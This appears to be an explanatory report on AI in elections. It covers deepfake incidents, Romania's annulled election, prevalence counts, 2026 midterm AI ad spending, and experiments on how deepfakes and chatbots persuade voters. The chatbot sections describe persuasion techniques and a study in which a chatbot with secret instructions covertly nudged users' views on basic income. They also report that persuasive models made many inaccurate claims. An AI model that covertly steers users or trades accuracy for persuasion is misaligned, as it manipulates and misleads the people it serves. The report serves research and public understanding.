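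The video was a cheapfake that needed only a performer and some printed props. Local officials could expose it quickly because they knew what their envelopes looked like. Its likely purpose was to make people distrust the count, but the election gave little evidence of whether it worked, because Trump won Pennsylvania and his supporters had no defeat to blame on destroyed ballots.

### Why a Romanian court annulled an election

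No authority threw out the results in New Hampshire, Slovakia or Ireland. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the country's entire presidential election on 6 December 2024, two days before the run-off, but deepfakes played little or no part in that case. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put in single figures, had won the first round with about 23 per cent of the vote.

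The court relied on intelligence documents that Romania's president had declassified two days earlier. They described thousands of coordinated TikTok accounts that became active shortly before the vote, and payments to influencers who promoted Georgescu without disclosing that they were paid. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. The judges objected to the hidden money and to the way his supporters had gained attention on TikTok. They did not identify any deepfakes, and the same campaign could have run entirely on real footage of the candidate. The case may come up in discussions of deepfakes because the ruling mentions the non-transparent use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence".

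The judges annulled the election because they concluded that the TikTok campaign had misled voters and given one candidate an unfair advantage. They did not estimate how many votes it had moved. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, responded in January 2025 that a court should not annul an election based on classified intelligence alone, and that the effect of an online campaign on voters is particularly hard to prove. Romanians voted again in May 2025, with Georgescu barred from standing, and elected the mayor of Bucharest, Nicușor Dan.

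## How much synthetic media appeared in recent elections

Some researchers estimate how common synthetic media is during elections by listing known examples from news reports, labels and their own viewing. Others run detection software on a large sample of posts to estimate which images were made by AI. The software misses some AI images and flags some real ones, but researchers can measure how often this happens, which they can't do for the examples a list leaves out.

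### The lists from 2024

Kapoor and Narayanan took their 78 election deepfakes from Wired magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world. They judged that half of the 78, or 39, involved no intent to deceive. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to supporters.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, counted 27 viral cases of synthetic media across the British, French and European Parliament elections of 2024. VICE reported that the institute found almost no evidence that AI had affected the results. Because the count included only viral items, it would miss a fake that circulated in a single town.

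Brennen and colleagues, who had found 71 examples, wrote for Brookings that three other databases also held fewer than 100. A Purdue University team counted just under 500, because it also included posts by ordinary users and went back as far as 2017. The totals depend so much on what each team included that none of them gives a rate.

### A sample from Canada in 2025

Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, estimated how common deepfakes were among images posted on social media. They collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April 2025, around the federal vote on 28 April. On X, they searched for election keywords such as party leaders' names, and left out reposts and accounts with fewer than 100 followers. They ran the images through a detector trained on more than five million pictures.

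The study calls any AI-generated image a deepfake, so its figures include images that show no real person. The detector flagged 5.9 per cent of the images. The rate was 7.9 per cent on X, 3.3 per cent on Reddit and 2.2 per cent on Bluesky, although the Reddit figure comes from only 1,440 posts.

In a hand-checked test, the detector caught 77.9 per cent of the AI images and wrongly flagged 0.8 per cent of the real ones. If it did equally well on the full sample, the true share of AI images was:

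(5.9 − 0.8) ÷ (77.9 − 0.8) = 0.066, or 6.6 per cent

The overall figure is therefore slightly too low, as the researchers say. The same correction lowers the figure for Bluesky, because about a third of the few images flagged there would be real. The correction is rough, since the 0.8 per cent is based on only eight or nine mistakes.

AI images made up 9.2 per cent of the images posted by right-leaning accounts and 3.9 per cent of those posted by left-leaning ones. Part of the gap arose because most left-leaning posts were on Bluesky, where AI images were rare on both sides. On X alone, the figures were 9.7 and 6.5 per cent. A language model estimated each author's politics from five recent posts, and often could not determine a leaning.

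Another AI model sorted the flagged images by apparent purpose. Livernoche and colleagues report that 49.4 per cent were benign or non-political, though they describe this share as most of the images. The rest included attacks on politicians, conspiracy stories and propaganda for a party or leader.

Few people saw the AI images posted on X. They made up 7.9 per cent of the image posts collected but drew only 0.5 per cent of the views, so the average AI image got roughly one-seventeenth as many views as the average other image. The politically harmful ones drew 0.1 per cent. Most accounts that posted many AI images had modest followings. X does not seem to have suppressed the images by deleting them, because six months later 13.8 per cent of the AI posts were gone, compared with 13.0 per cent of the others.

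Fabricated pictures that looked like news photographs were less common but drew more views than most of the other political categories, so the researchers worry more about a few credible forgeries than about many crude ones. The study fits the argument that extra misinformation mostly goes unseen, at least for still images on these platforms. It did not cover voice clones, video, Facebook, TikTok or private messages, so it would have missed both the New Hampshire robocall and the false Connolly bulletin.

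### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

Paid advertisements are easier to track than ordinary posts because firms already record what campaigns buy. The Wesleyan Media Project (2026), a research group that monitors American political advertising, published its first count of AI-made advertisements on 28 May 2026. It found 33, with $19.7 million spent on showing them. Twenty had first appeared since the start of April.

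*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) listed 164 AI-generated advertisements by 4 September. The total had risen to 220 by 11 October, according to *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026), and the advertisements had been shown across 34 states at a cost of more than $137 million. The Wesleyan Media Project had identified less than $50,000 of such spending for the whole 2024 campaign.

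| | 28 May | 4 September | 11 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements | 33 | 164 | 220 |
| Spending | $19.7 million | just under $80 million | over $137 million |
| Republican or conservative share of advertisements | 70% | 80% | 81% |
| Democratic or liberal share of advertisements | 18% | 11% | 12% |
| Advertisements with an AI disclaimer | 48% | 31% | 27% |

The group's staff find AI advertisements by following news reports, searching for ads that carry an AI disclaimer, and watching for synthetic visuals as they review campaign advertising. AdImpact, which tracks political advertising, estimates how much each sponsor spent on broadcast television, streaming and online ads. The list includes anything that AI generated or enhanced, so the $137 million does not measure deception. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) points out that an entry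 can be a deepfake of an opponent or a synthetic handshake used in place of stock footage.

That figure is almost certainly too low as a measure of AI use. No federal rule requires a label, and only 30 states require one of some kind. Michael Franz, who co-directs the project, said in May that his team could catch obvious deepfakes, such as one of Barack Obama patting a Republican candidate for governor of Maine on the back while the candidate holds a pile of cash. The team would miss subtler uses, and there are probably many of them. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, which Greenwood cites, 83 per cent of political professionals said they used AI tools for work at least once a week, up from 59 per cent a year earlier.

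The group's search method also affects the trends in the table. In May its staff had only just started going through the advertisements themselves, so the first list relied heavily on press reports and on searches for disclaimers, which find labelled advertisements. Once the staff began spotting AI visuals on their own, they would have added more unlabelled ones, which probably explains some of the fall from 48 to 27 per cent. Some of the growth between May and September may also be old advertisements that the group found late.

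Even so, most of the known advertisements had no label. In September, unlabelled advertisements made up 69 per cent of the list but 78 per cent of the spending, or about $62 million.

The partisan gap was even wider in spending, with Republican campaigns and groups accounting for 88 per cent of the total by October. Travis Ridout, another co-director, told Rogelberg that Republican voters were more likely to react neutrally or favourably to AI because their leaders had supported the industry. Staff and reporters notice deepfakes more easily than unremarkable backgrounds, so the search method could exaggerate the gap if Democrats used AI mainly for backgrounds. That is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because more Republicans than Democrats in the consultants' survey reported using AI every day.

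After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) credited this higher figure to Loreben Tuquero, a reporter at the journalism institute Poynter, and added that 90 per cent of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups. Spending could plausibly have risen by $50 million in the last weeks of the campaign, but Deck did not say who did the counting, so the figure may not continue Wesleyan's series.

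Either total is a small part of American political advertising. In May, the $19.7 million was about 1 per cent of the nearly $2 billion spent in congressional and governors' races. AdImpact forecasts spending of $11.6 billion for the whole election cycle (TV Technology, *2026 Election Cycle to Hit Record $11.6 Billion Ad Spend*), which would make $187 million about 1.6 per cent. Any synthetic ads the trackers missed would make the true share higher.

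### The advertisements about James Talarico

AI appeared almost exclusively in attack advertisements, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026). A typical one put a real politician into an invented scene. An April advertisement from a Republican group in Ohio shows a lifelike Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, staying too long at a birthday party, stabbing at the leftover cake and pocketing a noisemaker. The narrator says, "Party's over, Sherrod" (Shuham, 2026, *Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'?*). The deepfake conveys an ordinary political opinion, that Brown has been in politics too long.

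The advertisements about Talarico in Texas made more serious claims. In the NRSC's March video, a synthetic Talarico read out posts that the real one had written. By June, the conservative group Citizens for Sanity had released a video of a synthetic Talarico in a dress like Julie Andrews's in *The Sound of Music*, singing a version of "My Favorite Things" about transgender children. The group paid a six-figure sum to promote the video, which drew millions of views online, according to *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026).

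Hardly anyone would have taken the song for a real performance, but a viewer could still come away believing that it exaggerated a position Talarico really held. A disclosure label would not resolve this, because a voter can know that a video is fake without knowing whether the claim in it is false.

Paxton, who had beaten Cornyn for the Republican nomination, went further in early September. His campaign's advertisement showed Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue on God and gender that he never gave. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reported on the advertisement on 9 September. Texas's law on election deepfakes did not yet apply, because it covers only the last 30 days of the campaign.

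Talarico answered the attacks in some of his own ads. In one, he walks through a warehouse full of televisions showing the attacks and tells viewers that he is not a member of the Chinese Communist Party and does not support sex-change surgery for children. Another, about data centres, includes the line "Made by humans, not AI." Shuham (2026), in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*, describes this as a wider Democratic strategy of treating the fakes as proof that Republicans couldn't be trusted. Ridout warned that candidates might spend more of their time fighting misinformation and less of it presenting their platforms, as Talarico did when he paid for airtime to deny being a Communist.

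Spending figures show only part of the reach of such material, because a candidate can post a deepfake on his own account for free and leave reporters and opponents to spread it. Paxton himself spent almost nothing on advertising between 8 and 27 September, when total advertising spending in the Texas race was more than $112 million, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. Outside groups paid for 82.5 per cent of that total.

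### Whether the advertisements swayed voters

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his seat. These results can't establish that AI-generated ads failed to sway voters, though that is the obvious conclusion and may be true. An NPR report by Javaid (2026) states it in its title, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*.

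A national swing against the president's party is easily big enough to hide a two-point effect from deepfakes in either direction. Suppose Talarico would have won by six points without the deepfakes. If they lost him two points, he would have won by four, and the headlines would have been the same. If they backfired and gained him two, he would have won by eight, which also looks like a good year for Democrats.

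The results rule out the claim that heavy use of deepfakes can reliably defeat a candidate. Talarico won even though Texas had not elected a Democratic senator since 1988. The results provide very little evidence about forgeries meant to pass as real, because the deepfake of a candidate singing in a dress was not meant to be believed.

Comparing states would not solve the problem, because a state with many AI advertisements probably had more Republican advertising of every kind. Between 28 September and 11 October, advertising supporting Republicans in Senate races totalled $267 million, compared with $196 million for Democrats.

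A group that decided against a deepfake of Talarico would most likely have bought a conventional attack with the same message. AI's contribution is the difference between the effects of the two advertisements, which could be close to zero even if the deepfake moved votes. It could also be negative, since voters may object to the deepfake. In a poll by the foundation of the consultants' association, 95 per cent of likely voters called it unacceptable for a campaign to fake a video of an opponent saying something they never said. But people often tell pollsters that they dislike negative campaigning, and disapproval of a tactic doesn't show that anyone changed their vote over it.

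Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI and had much left to try. They had an interest in saying so after heavy losses, but the most effective uses may still lie ahead. Some sponsors may not have been seeking votes. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates that AI campaign videos spread mainly among online influencers who already support the candidate, which can bring in donations and followers without winning over anyone in the district.

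A campaign could test the effect by randomly dividing the households it reaches by streaming into three equal groups. One would see the AI version of an attack ad, another a conventional version and the third an unrelated ad. The campaign would then survey all three groups about the candidates. The difference between the first two groups' answers would show what AI added, regardless of any national swing.

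## Experiments on whether fake video and audio deceive voters

Since 2019, researchers have run randomised experiments, mostly in online surveys, on how political deepfakes affect viewers. They measure whether viewers believe the event happened, whether they think worse of the politician, and whether they would vote differently. A deepfake can have one of these effects without the others. For example, someone may dismiss a clip as fake but still like the politician less, or believe it and still vote for them.

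### The first experiments

In 2020 two researchers at Loughborough University published the first experiment on whether a political deepfake deceives people. They used a BuzzFeed video in which a synthetic Barack Obama calls Donald Trump "a total and complete dipshit". About two-thirds of their 2,005 British participants saw a short excerpt that ended with the insult. The rest saw the full video, which goes on to show the comedian Jordan Peele supplying Obama's voice. The researchers then asked everyone whether Obama had ever called Trump a dipshit.

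About 16 per cent of those who saw an excerpt said yes, compared with 17 per cent of those who saw the full video, so hiding the trick did not deceive more people. It did leave more people unsure, with 36 per cent answering "I don't know" after an excerpt and 27.5 per cent after the full video. Every participant saw some version of the video, so the experiment can't show how many would have said yes without seeing it. Some may have assumed that Obama had used the word in private.

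For *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?*, Dobber, Metoui and colleagues (2020) made a deepfake of a leading politician from the CDA, a Dutch Christian Democratic party. They altered five seconds of interview footage so that he joked, "as Christ would say: don't crucify me for it", and tested it on 278 people in October 2019. Those who saw the fake rated the politician 4.31 out of 7, while those who saw the original interview rated him 4.62, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. Ratings of his party did not clearly fall. The researchers admitted that his mouth sometimes moved like a ventriloquist's dummy, but only 12 of the 84 people who doubted the clip said it was probably manipulated.

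The experiment also tested whether a forger could do more damage by aiming the joke at Christians, but it found only weak evidence for this. Christians as a whole did not react more strongly, and the clearest drop was among non-religious participants. There were larger drops among people who prayed at least weekly and had voted CDA, but this compared 14 people with 10. The drop in their rating of the politician is statistically significant only if one assumes in advance that the joke could not have helped him.

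### Comparing deepfakes with text, audio and cheapfakes

Experts tend to see video as the most dangerous format. The 54 surveyed for *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026) gave video deepfakes an average threat rating of 6.19 out of 7, compared with 5.57 for fake text.

Barari, Lucas and Munger tested that view on 5,724 Americans in autumn 2020 for *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, which did not appear in a journal until 2025. Working with industry partners and a professional actor, they invented a scandal about Elizabeth Warren, who had run for the Democratic presidential nomination that year. Participants scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of real stories about the Democratic candidates. Depending on the group, the feed also contained the scandal as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a written story or a skit with an impersonator. Another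 group saw a conventional attack ad against Warren, and a comparison group saw only the real stories.

The video deceived 42 per cent of the people who saw it, the audio 44 per cent and the text 42 per cent, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. If the six groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on the difference between any two was a little over four points, so the experiment would have detected a large advantage for video but could have missed a two- or three-point advantage.

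The deepfake lowered people's opinion of Warren, but not significantly more than the fake audio or text did, or even the attack advertisement. The comparison with the advertisement probably matters most to a campaign, which can buy one without risking a scandal of its own. Lucas attributes the results to partisanship, arguing that people doubt a scandal that hurts their own party, whatever the evidence.

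In a separate task, the same participants watched eight news clips and tried to pick out the deepfakes. Only 21 per cent recognised a fake Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89 per cent recognised a fake Trump announcing his resignation. Partisans also rejected real clips that embarrassed their own side. For example, 50 per cent of Republicans but only 20 per cent of Democrats accepted genuine footage of Obama hinting to the Russian president at a post-election deal. These scores aren't comparable with the 42 per cent in the Warren experiment, because participants in this task knew to look for fakes.

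Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, compared a deepfake with simpler fakes that supported the same false claim. In spring 2023 they showed each of 802 Austrians one of four versions of an interview with Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One group saw the real clip, in which she talks about Christian values. A second group saw that clip under a caption claiming that she would welcome only Christian refugees from Ukraine. A third saw a "cheapfake", which kept the false caption and spliced in audio from her other interviews. The fourth saw a deepfake, for which a voice imitator recorded invented words about favouring Christian refugees and an app changed von der Leyen's lip movements to match.

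The table gives each version's effect compared with the real clip, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks a difference that could be due to chance.

| Version | Loss of credibility | Increase in false belief about her | Drop in rating of her integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real clip, false caption | 0.26* | 0.23* | 0.12* |
| Cheapfake | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.18* |
| Deepfake | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Viewers found the deepfake the least credible, but it was the only version that clearly lowered their opinion of von der Leyen. The difference between the deepfake and the cheapfake could be due to chance, so this does not prove that the deepfake did more harm. The cheapfake was at least as effective at spreading the false belief. The videos changed belief in only one of the four false statements Weikmann and colleagues asked about, the one about von der Leyen's own views.

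*How persuasive are political cheapfakes disseminated via social media?* (Hameleers, van der Meer and Vliegenthart, 2025) found a similar result in experiments with 874 and 733 people. Edited videos were no more credible than false text or still images. The videos could mislead people when other users appeared to endorse them, which suggests that a fake's apparent popularity may matter more than its format.

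### Thinking worse of a politician without believing the video

Viewers gave the von der Leyen deepfake low credibility on average, but a minority who believed it could have accounted for all the harm. Weikmann and colleagues tested this explanation for the false belief about her refugee policy and found no evidence that the videos had spread it by convincing people that the footage was credible.

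A longer study by Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and three colleagues had a similar result. In 2021 they surveyed more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands three times within about a week. The American deepfake showed the Democratic leader Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the rioters who had broken into the Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, attacking immigrants. Petrova (2026) reports in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* that participants found the fakes far less believable than genuine speeches, but their ratings of both politicians still fell. The damage had largely faded by the end of the week.

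Fact-checks made people believe the fakes even less but did not repair the politicians' ratings. Clark and Lewandowsky's *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* likewise found that a deepfake could influence viewers who had been warned about it. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, offers an explanation in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026): seeing a public figure do something bad can leave negative feelings even if the viewer knows the footage is synthetic.

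Pelosi's and Buma's own supporters reacted most strongly, partly because opponents already rated them so low that their ratings had little room to fall. But in the earlier Dutch experiment, the crucifixion joke hurt the politician among people who had not voted for his party and hardly affected those who had. The content may explain the difference, since a loyal voter can easily forgive a bad pun, while sympathy for the Capitol rioters would contradict much of what Pelosi's supporters liked about her. Dobber and colleagues also had only 60 CDA voters, too few to detect a modest drop.

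More extreme fakes can do more damage even though fewer people believe them. In another American and Dutch experiment, with 1,187 participants, a plausible deepfake of a prominent Democrat was much more credible than implausible ones, but the implausible ones hurt the politician more.

### From opinions to votes

None of these experiments observed real votes, and few researchers asked how people would vote. Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025) did so in *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, which tested political deepfakes on 443 people in Ireland. They had a first-year undergraduate make the deepfakes with easily available online tools. The fakes depicted invented scandals about Simon Harris, a senior member of the government, and Mary Lou McDonald, an opposition leader.

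In some cases the deepfakes reduced people's reported intention to vote for the target by up to 20 per cent. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) reports larger falls for Harris, of 23 per cent for a video made with a paid service and 31 per cent for audio alone. The fakes of McDonald had no effect on voting intentions. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that they would vote for the politician, so a 20 per cent fall in the rating doesn't mean that the politician would lose a fifth of their voters. The researchers divided 443 people between two stories and several formats, which made the groups small, so chance could have had a large effect on the results.

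Sexually explicit deepfakes also lowered voting intentions in an American experiment with 1,904 participants. However, the politician was fictitious, so participants had no existing opinion of them.

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) reports three studies with more than 7,600 Americans. People were especially critical of deceptive uses of AI, but they did not view the parties responsible significantly less favourably. These results give little support to the hope of many Democrats that the Talarico deepfake advertisements would lose votes for their sponsor.

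### Whether better fakes have changed the result

Most of the evidence that video is no more deceptive than text comes from old deepfakes. Barari and colleagues' clips date from 2020, and several later papers also used older methods, including human voice imitators and visibly flawed lip movements. Current voice clones and video generators can avoid many of these problems.

People seem more likely to believe a fake when it is better made. In the Irish experiment, according to Hedrih, 6 per cent of people who read an invented story as plain text said they remembered the event. The figure was 14 per cent for audio or ordinary deepfake video and 25 per cent for video made with the paid service. But Murphy and colleagues concluded that deepfakes were not consistently more effective than text.

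For *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security* (2026), Amacher, Banner and colleagues used publicly available tools to make videos about a fictional housing ballot measure. They showed 632 Americans either a real speaker or an AI-made one, arguing for or against the measure. Only 16.4 per cent of those who saw an AI speaker identified it as fake, and their opinions changed about as much as those of people who saw a real speaker. The researchers call this evidence that deepfakes are as influential as real media, but they had no comparison group that watched nothing. They also counted movement in either direction as a change of opinion, so someone who answered carelessly the second time would look persuaded. The speakers were not politicians, so the experiment didn't test how voters react to a forged candidate.

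Viewers may still doubt a deepfake that has no technical flaws. *They would never say anything like this! Reasons to doubt political deepfakes* reports that viewers were more likely to doubt a fake because its message was far from reality than because they noticed glitches. Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025), in *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate From Reality?*, analysed 601 people's written reactions to three deepfakes. Those who distrusted the most plausible one mostly said that the politician was insincere, so they had apparently accepted the footage as real.

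Greater realism has probably made deepfakes more believable, but no experiment has yet overturned the older result. That would take a large experiment comparing a current, high-quality deepfake of a well-known politician with the same accusation in writing.

### AI-made attack advertisements

The Express Tribune (2026) reported that political strategists and experts thought early in the 2026 campaign that AI attack advertisements appeared to be working. It cited in support a study that found that people struggle to identify deepfakes and that deepfakes affect their opinions. Neither finding shows that AI attack advertisements work better than ordinary ones.

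*AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, in Campaigns & Elections, describes a more relevant test by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants. The foundation made two versions of an ad for an imaginary mayoral candidate from the same script, one with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions. Different respondents saw each version with and without a disclaimer. But the AI only delivered the candidate's own message, so the test could not measure the effect of attributing false words to an opponent.

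Commercial advertising provides a rough comparison. Greenwood (2026), in *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds*, reports on a test of 20 brand advertisements with 3,000 American consumers. The AI-made ads scored about 14 per cent lower on short-term effectiveness, even though many viewers could not tell which ads were AI-made. The AI-made ads did best with direct messages about a clear problem and solution, so the disadvantage might be smaller for a blunt political attack.

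### How surveys differ from campaigns

Survey participants have to watch the fake, but many voters would never see it. Livernoche and colleagues found that political deepfakes in Canada tended to draw even fewer views than non-political ones. Suppose a fake lowers a candidate's rating by 0.3 standard deviations among people who see it, and 20 per cent of voters see it. The average drop across the electorate is 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06 standard deviations, before any fading over time.

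The week-long experiment with Pelosi and Buma suggests that answers given within minutes of seeing a fake can greatly overstate how much damage remains by polling day, unless the fake appears at the last moment. Murphy and colleagues found no lasting effects in a follow-up with 300 people, but they had already told participants which stories were false. Their result is good evidence that this correction worked, but little evidence of how quickly a deepfake's effects fade without one.

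Survey participants see no rebuttal, and they may judge an invented candidate on a single clip because they know nothing else about that person. Political persuasion generally looks weaker outside surveys. A recent example is the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026).

Surveys may understate the danger of deepfakes. Asking people whether a story is true can make them suspicious. In the Irish experiment, a third of participants wrongly called a real story fake. Most participants also see a fake only once, whereas a campaign can pay to show it for weeks. Americans who saw the Pelosi deepfake twice thought even worse of her, though they found it no more believable the second time.

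## Experiments on persuasion by AI-written text and chatbots

Chatbots can argue with voters without forging a recording of anyone. They run on large language models, AI systems that write replies to a user's messages. In surveys, a few minutes of conversation with a chatbot can move political opinions by several points on a 100-point scale, and sometimes by more than ten. But as in the deepfake experiments, participants in these surveys are sure to see the material being tested. A 2026 field experiment tested a chatbot that people used for their own purposes and found an effect about a tenth as large.

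### What makes a chatbot persuasive

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) collected 76,977 responses from British adults. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for a set position, in conversations that averaged nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

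Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points more than a 200-word message by the same model, an advantage of 41 per cent. This implies that the message alone moved them by about seven points. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* likewise found that AI text can persuade without any conversation. But in the American studies that Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) report in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues' result is probably the better guide because their sample was so large.

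Both studies cast doubt on the fear that AI will persuade voters by tailoring arguments to each of them. Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain from tailoring, and Hackenburg and colleagues found a gain of only 0.43 points, even when the model was given a person's age, party and reasons for their opinion.

Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also built a scoring model to pick, from at least 12 possible replies, the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about six points to nine, matching the older version of GPT-4o. The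 researchers warn that people with little computing power could do the same. But their scoring model was a version of GPT-4o, so they didn't show that the whole system could run on a cheap computer.

The most persuasive of eight strategies was to give as many facts and as much evidence as possible, which moved opinions by 10.6 points. The bare instruction "Be as persuasive as you can" moved them by 8.3 points, and appealing to the listener's moral values moved them less than that. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

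Many of those claims were wrong. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, rated 81 per cent of all claims accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78 per cent under other strategies. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. With that combination, about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent.

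The falsehoods don't seem to make the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author, suspects that a model pushed to produce more and more facts runs out of true ones (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). If so, a chatbot that stuck to accurate claims might persuade nearly as well, and it could still mislead by leaving things out.

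In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues predicted that AI could outdo even elite human persuaders because it can produce information almost instantly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reported that result.

### Conversations about candidates

Opinions of well-known politicians are harder to move than opinions on policy. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Rand and other colleagues tested this with more than 2,300 Americans about two months before the 2024 presidential election. Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. About a third of the overall effect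 remained a month later (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*).

The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before those countries' 2025 elections. The chatbots moved opposing voters' attitudes and voting intentions by about ten points, which Waldron quotes Rand as calling "a shockingly large effect". The effect may have been smaller in the United States because Americans had already heard so much about Trump and Harris. An experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs fits this explanation, because it also produced shifts of more than ten points on a subject most voters had probably thought little about.

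Facts mattered here too, and the chatbots became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using any. In all three countries, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-leaning ones. Because an AI fact-checker could be politically biased, the researchers also had politically balanced groups of ordinary people check the claims, and these groups confirmed the pattern.

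### Petitions and donations

A higher rating on a survey commits the participant to nothing, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The 14,779 British participants talked with a chatbot about either the petition or a neutral topic. To sign, they had to visit a separate website and enter their name and email address. The persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. It also made people more likely to donate to the organisation behind the petition.

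Supplying facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. Combining all the strategies was best for getting signatures, at 23.7 points. The researchers found no correlation between the effects on opinions and on signatures, but their evidence is fairly weak because the first experiment compared only 15 combinations of model and conversation type. Its correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value of around 0.5.

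Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. This suggests a chatbot might help a campaign more by getting supporters to act than by converting opponents. It doesn't establish whether a chatbot could get supporters to vote, because signing a petition takes only a minute and these participants had just spent seven minutes discussing it.

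### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and users noticed at once. A company that wanted to influence an election would presumably be more careful. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested this more careful approach in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

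They built a chatbot service with the usual features, such as web search and voice input, and invited nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to try it. The 4,423 who enrolled used it for four weeks so that they would get to know it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups for the next eight weeks:

- 1,422 people used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen without conditions.
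- 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot.
- 632 people also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end had a single conversation with one that openly argued against their view on basic income.

Under its secret instructions, the chatbot had to wait until a conversation touched on a topic like jobs, taxes or automation. It could then slip in a sentence or two about basic income, at most once per conversation. The researchers chose basic income partly because it comes up naturally in questions about work and money. They also expected opinions on it to be easy to change, because few American politicians have talked about it much.

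After eight weeks, the covert chatbot had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations towards the side it argued for, with a margin of error that just reaches zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. On paying every adult citizen $1,500 a month, the covert chatbot changed support by about one percentage point (the true effect could be anything from none to nearly four points), and the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

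### Why the two effects differ about tenfold

After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economic news story to the service for all participants, to give the subject more chances to come up. Even so, 40 per cent of the covert group never encountered it, and it came up in only about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations.

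Assignment to the covert chatbot raised the share of people who had at least one conversation arguing against their view by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only those people, the effect on them was:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 = 0.067 standard deviations

The researchers' figure, calculated from unrounded numbers, is 0.068. People missing the message therefore explains a factor of two, and a factor of about five remains. Some of that is probably because the effect fades, since the open conversation's effect was measured immediately, while a covert remark might have been weeks old by the final survey. To examine this, Velez and colleagues looked separately at people who had discussed a suitable subject in the 24 hours before the survey.

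| | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
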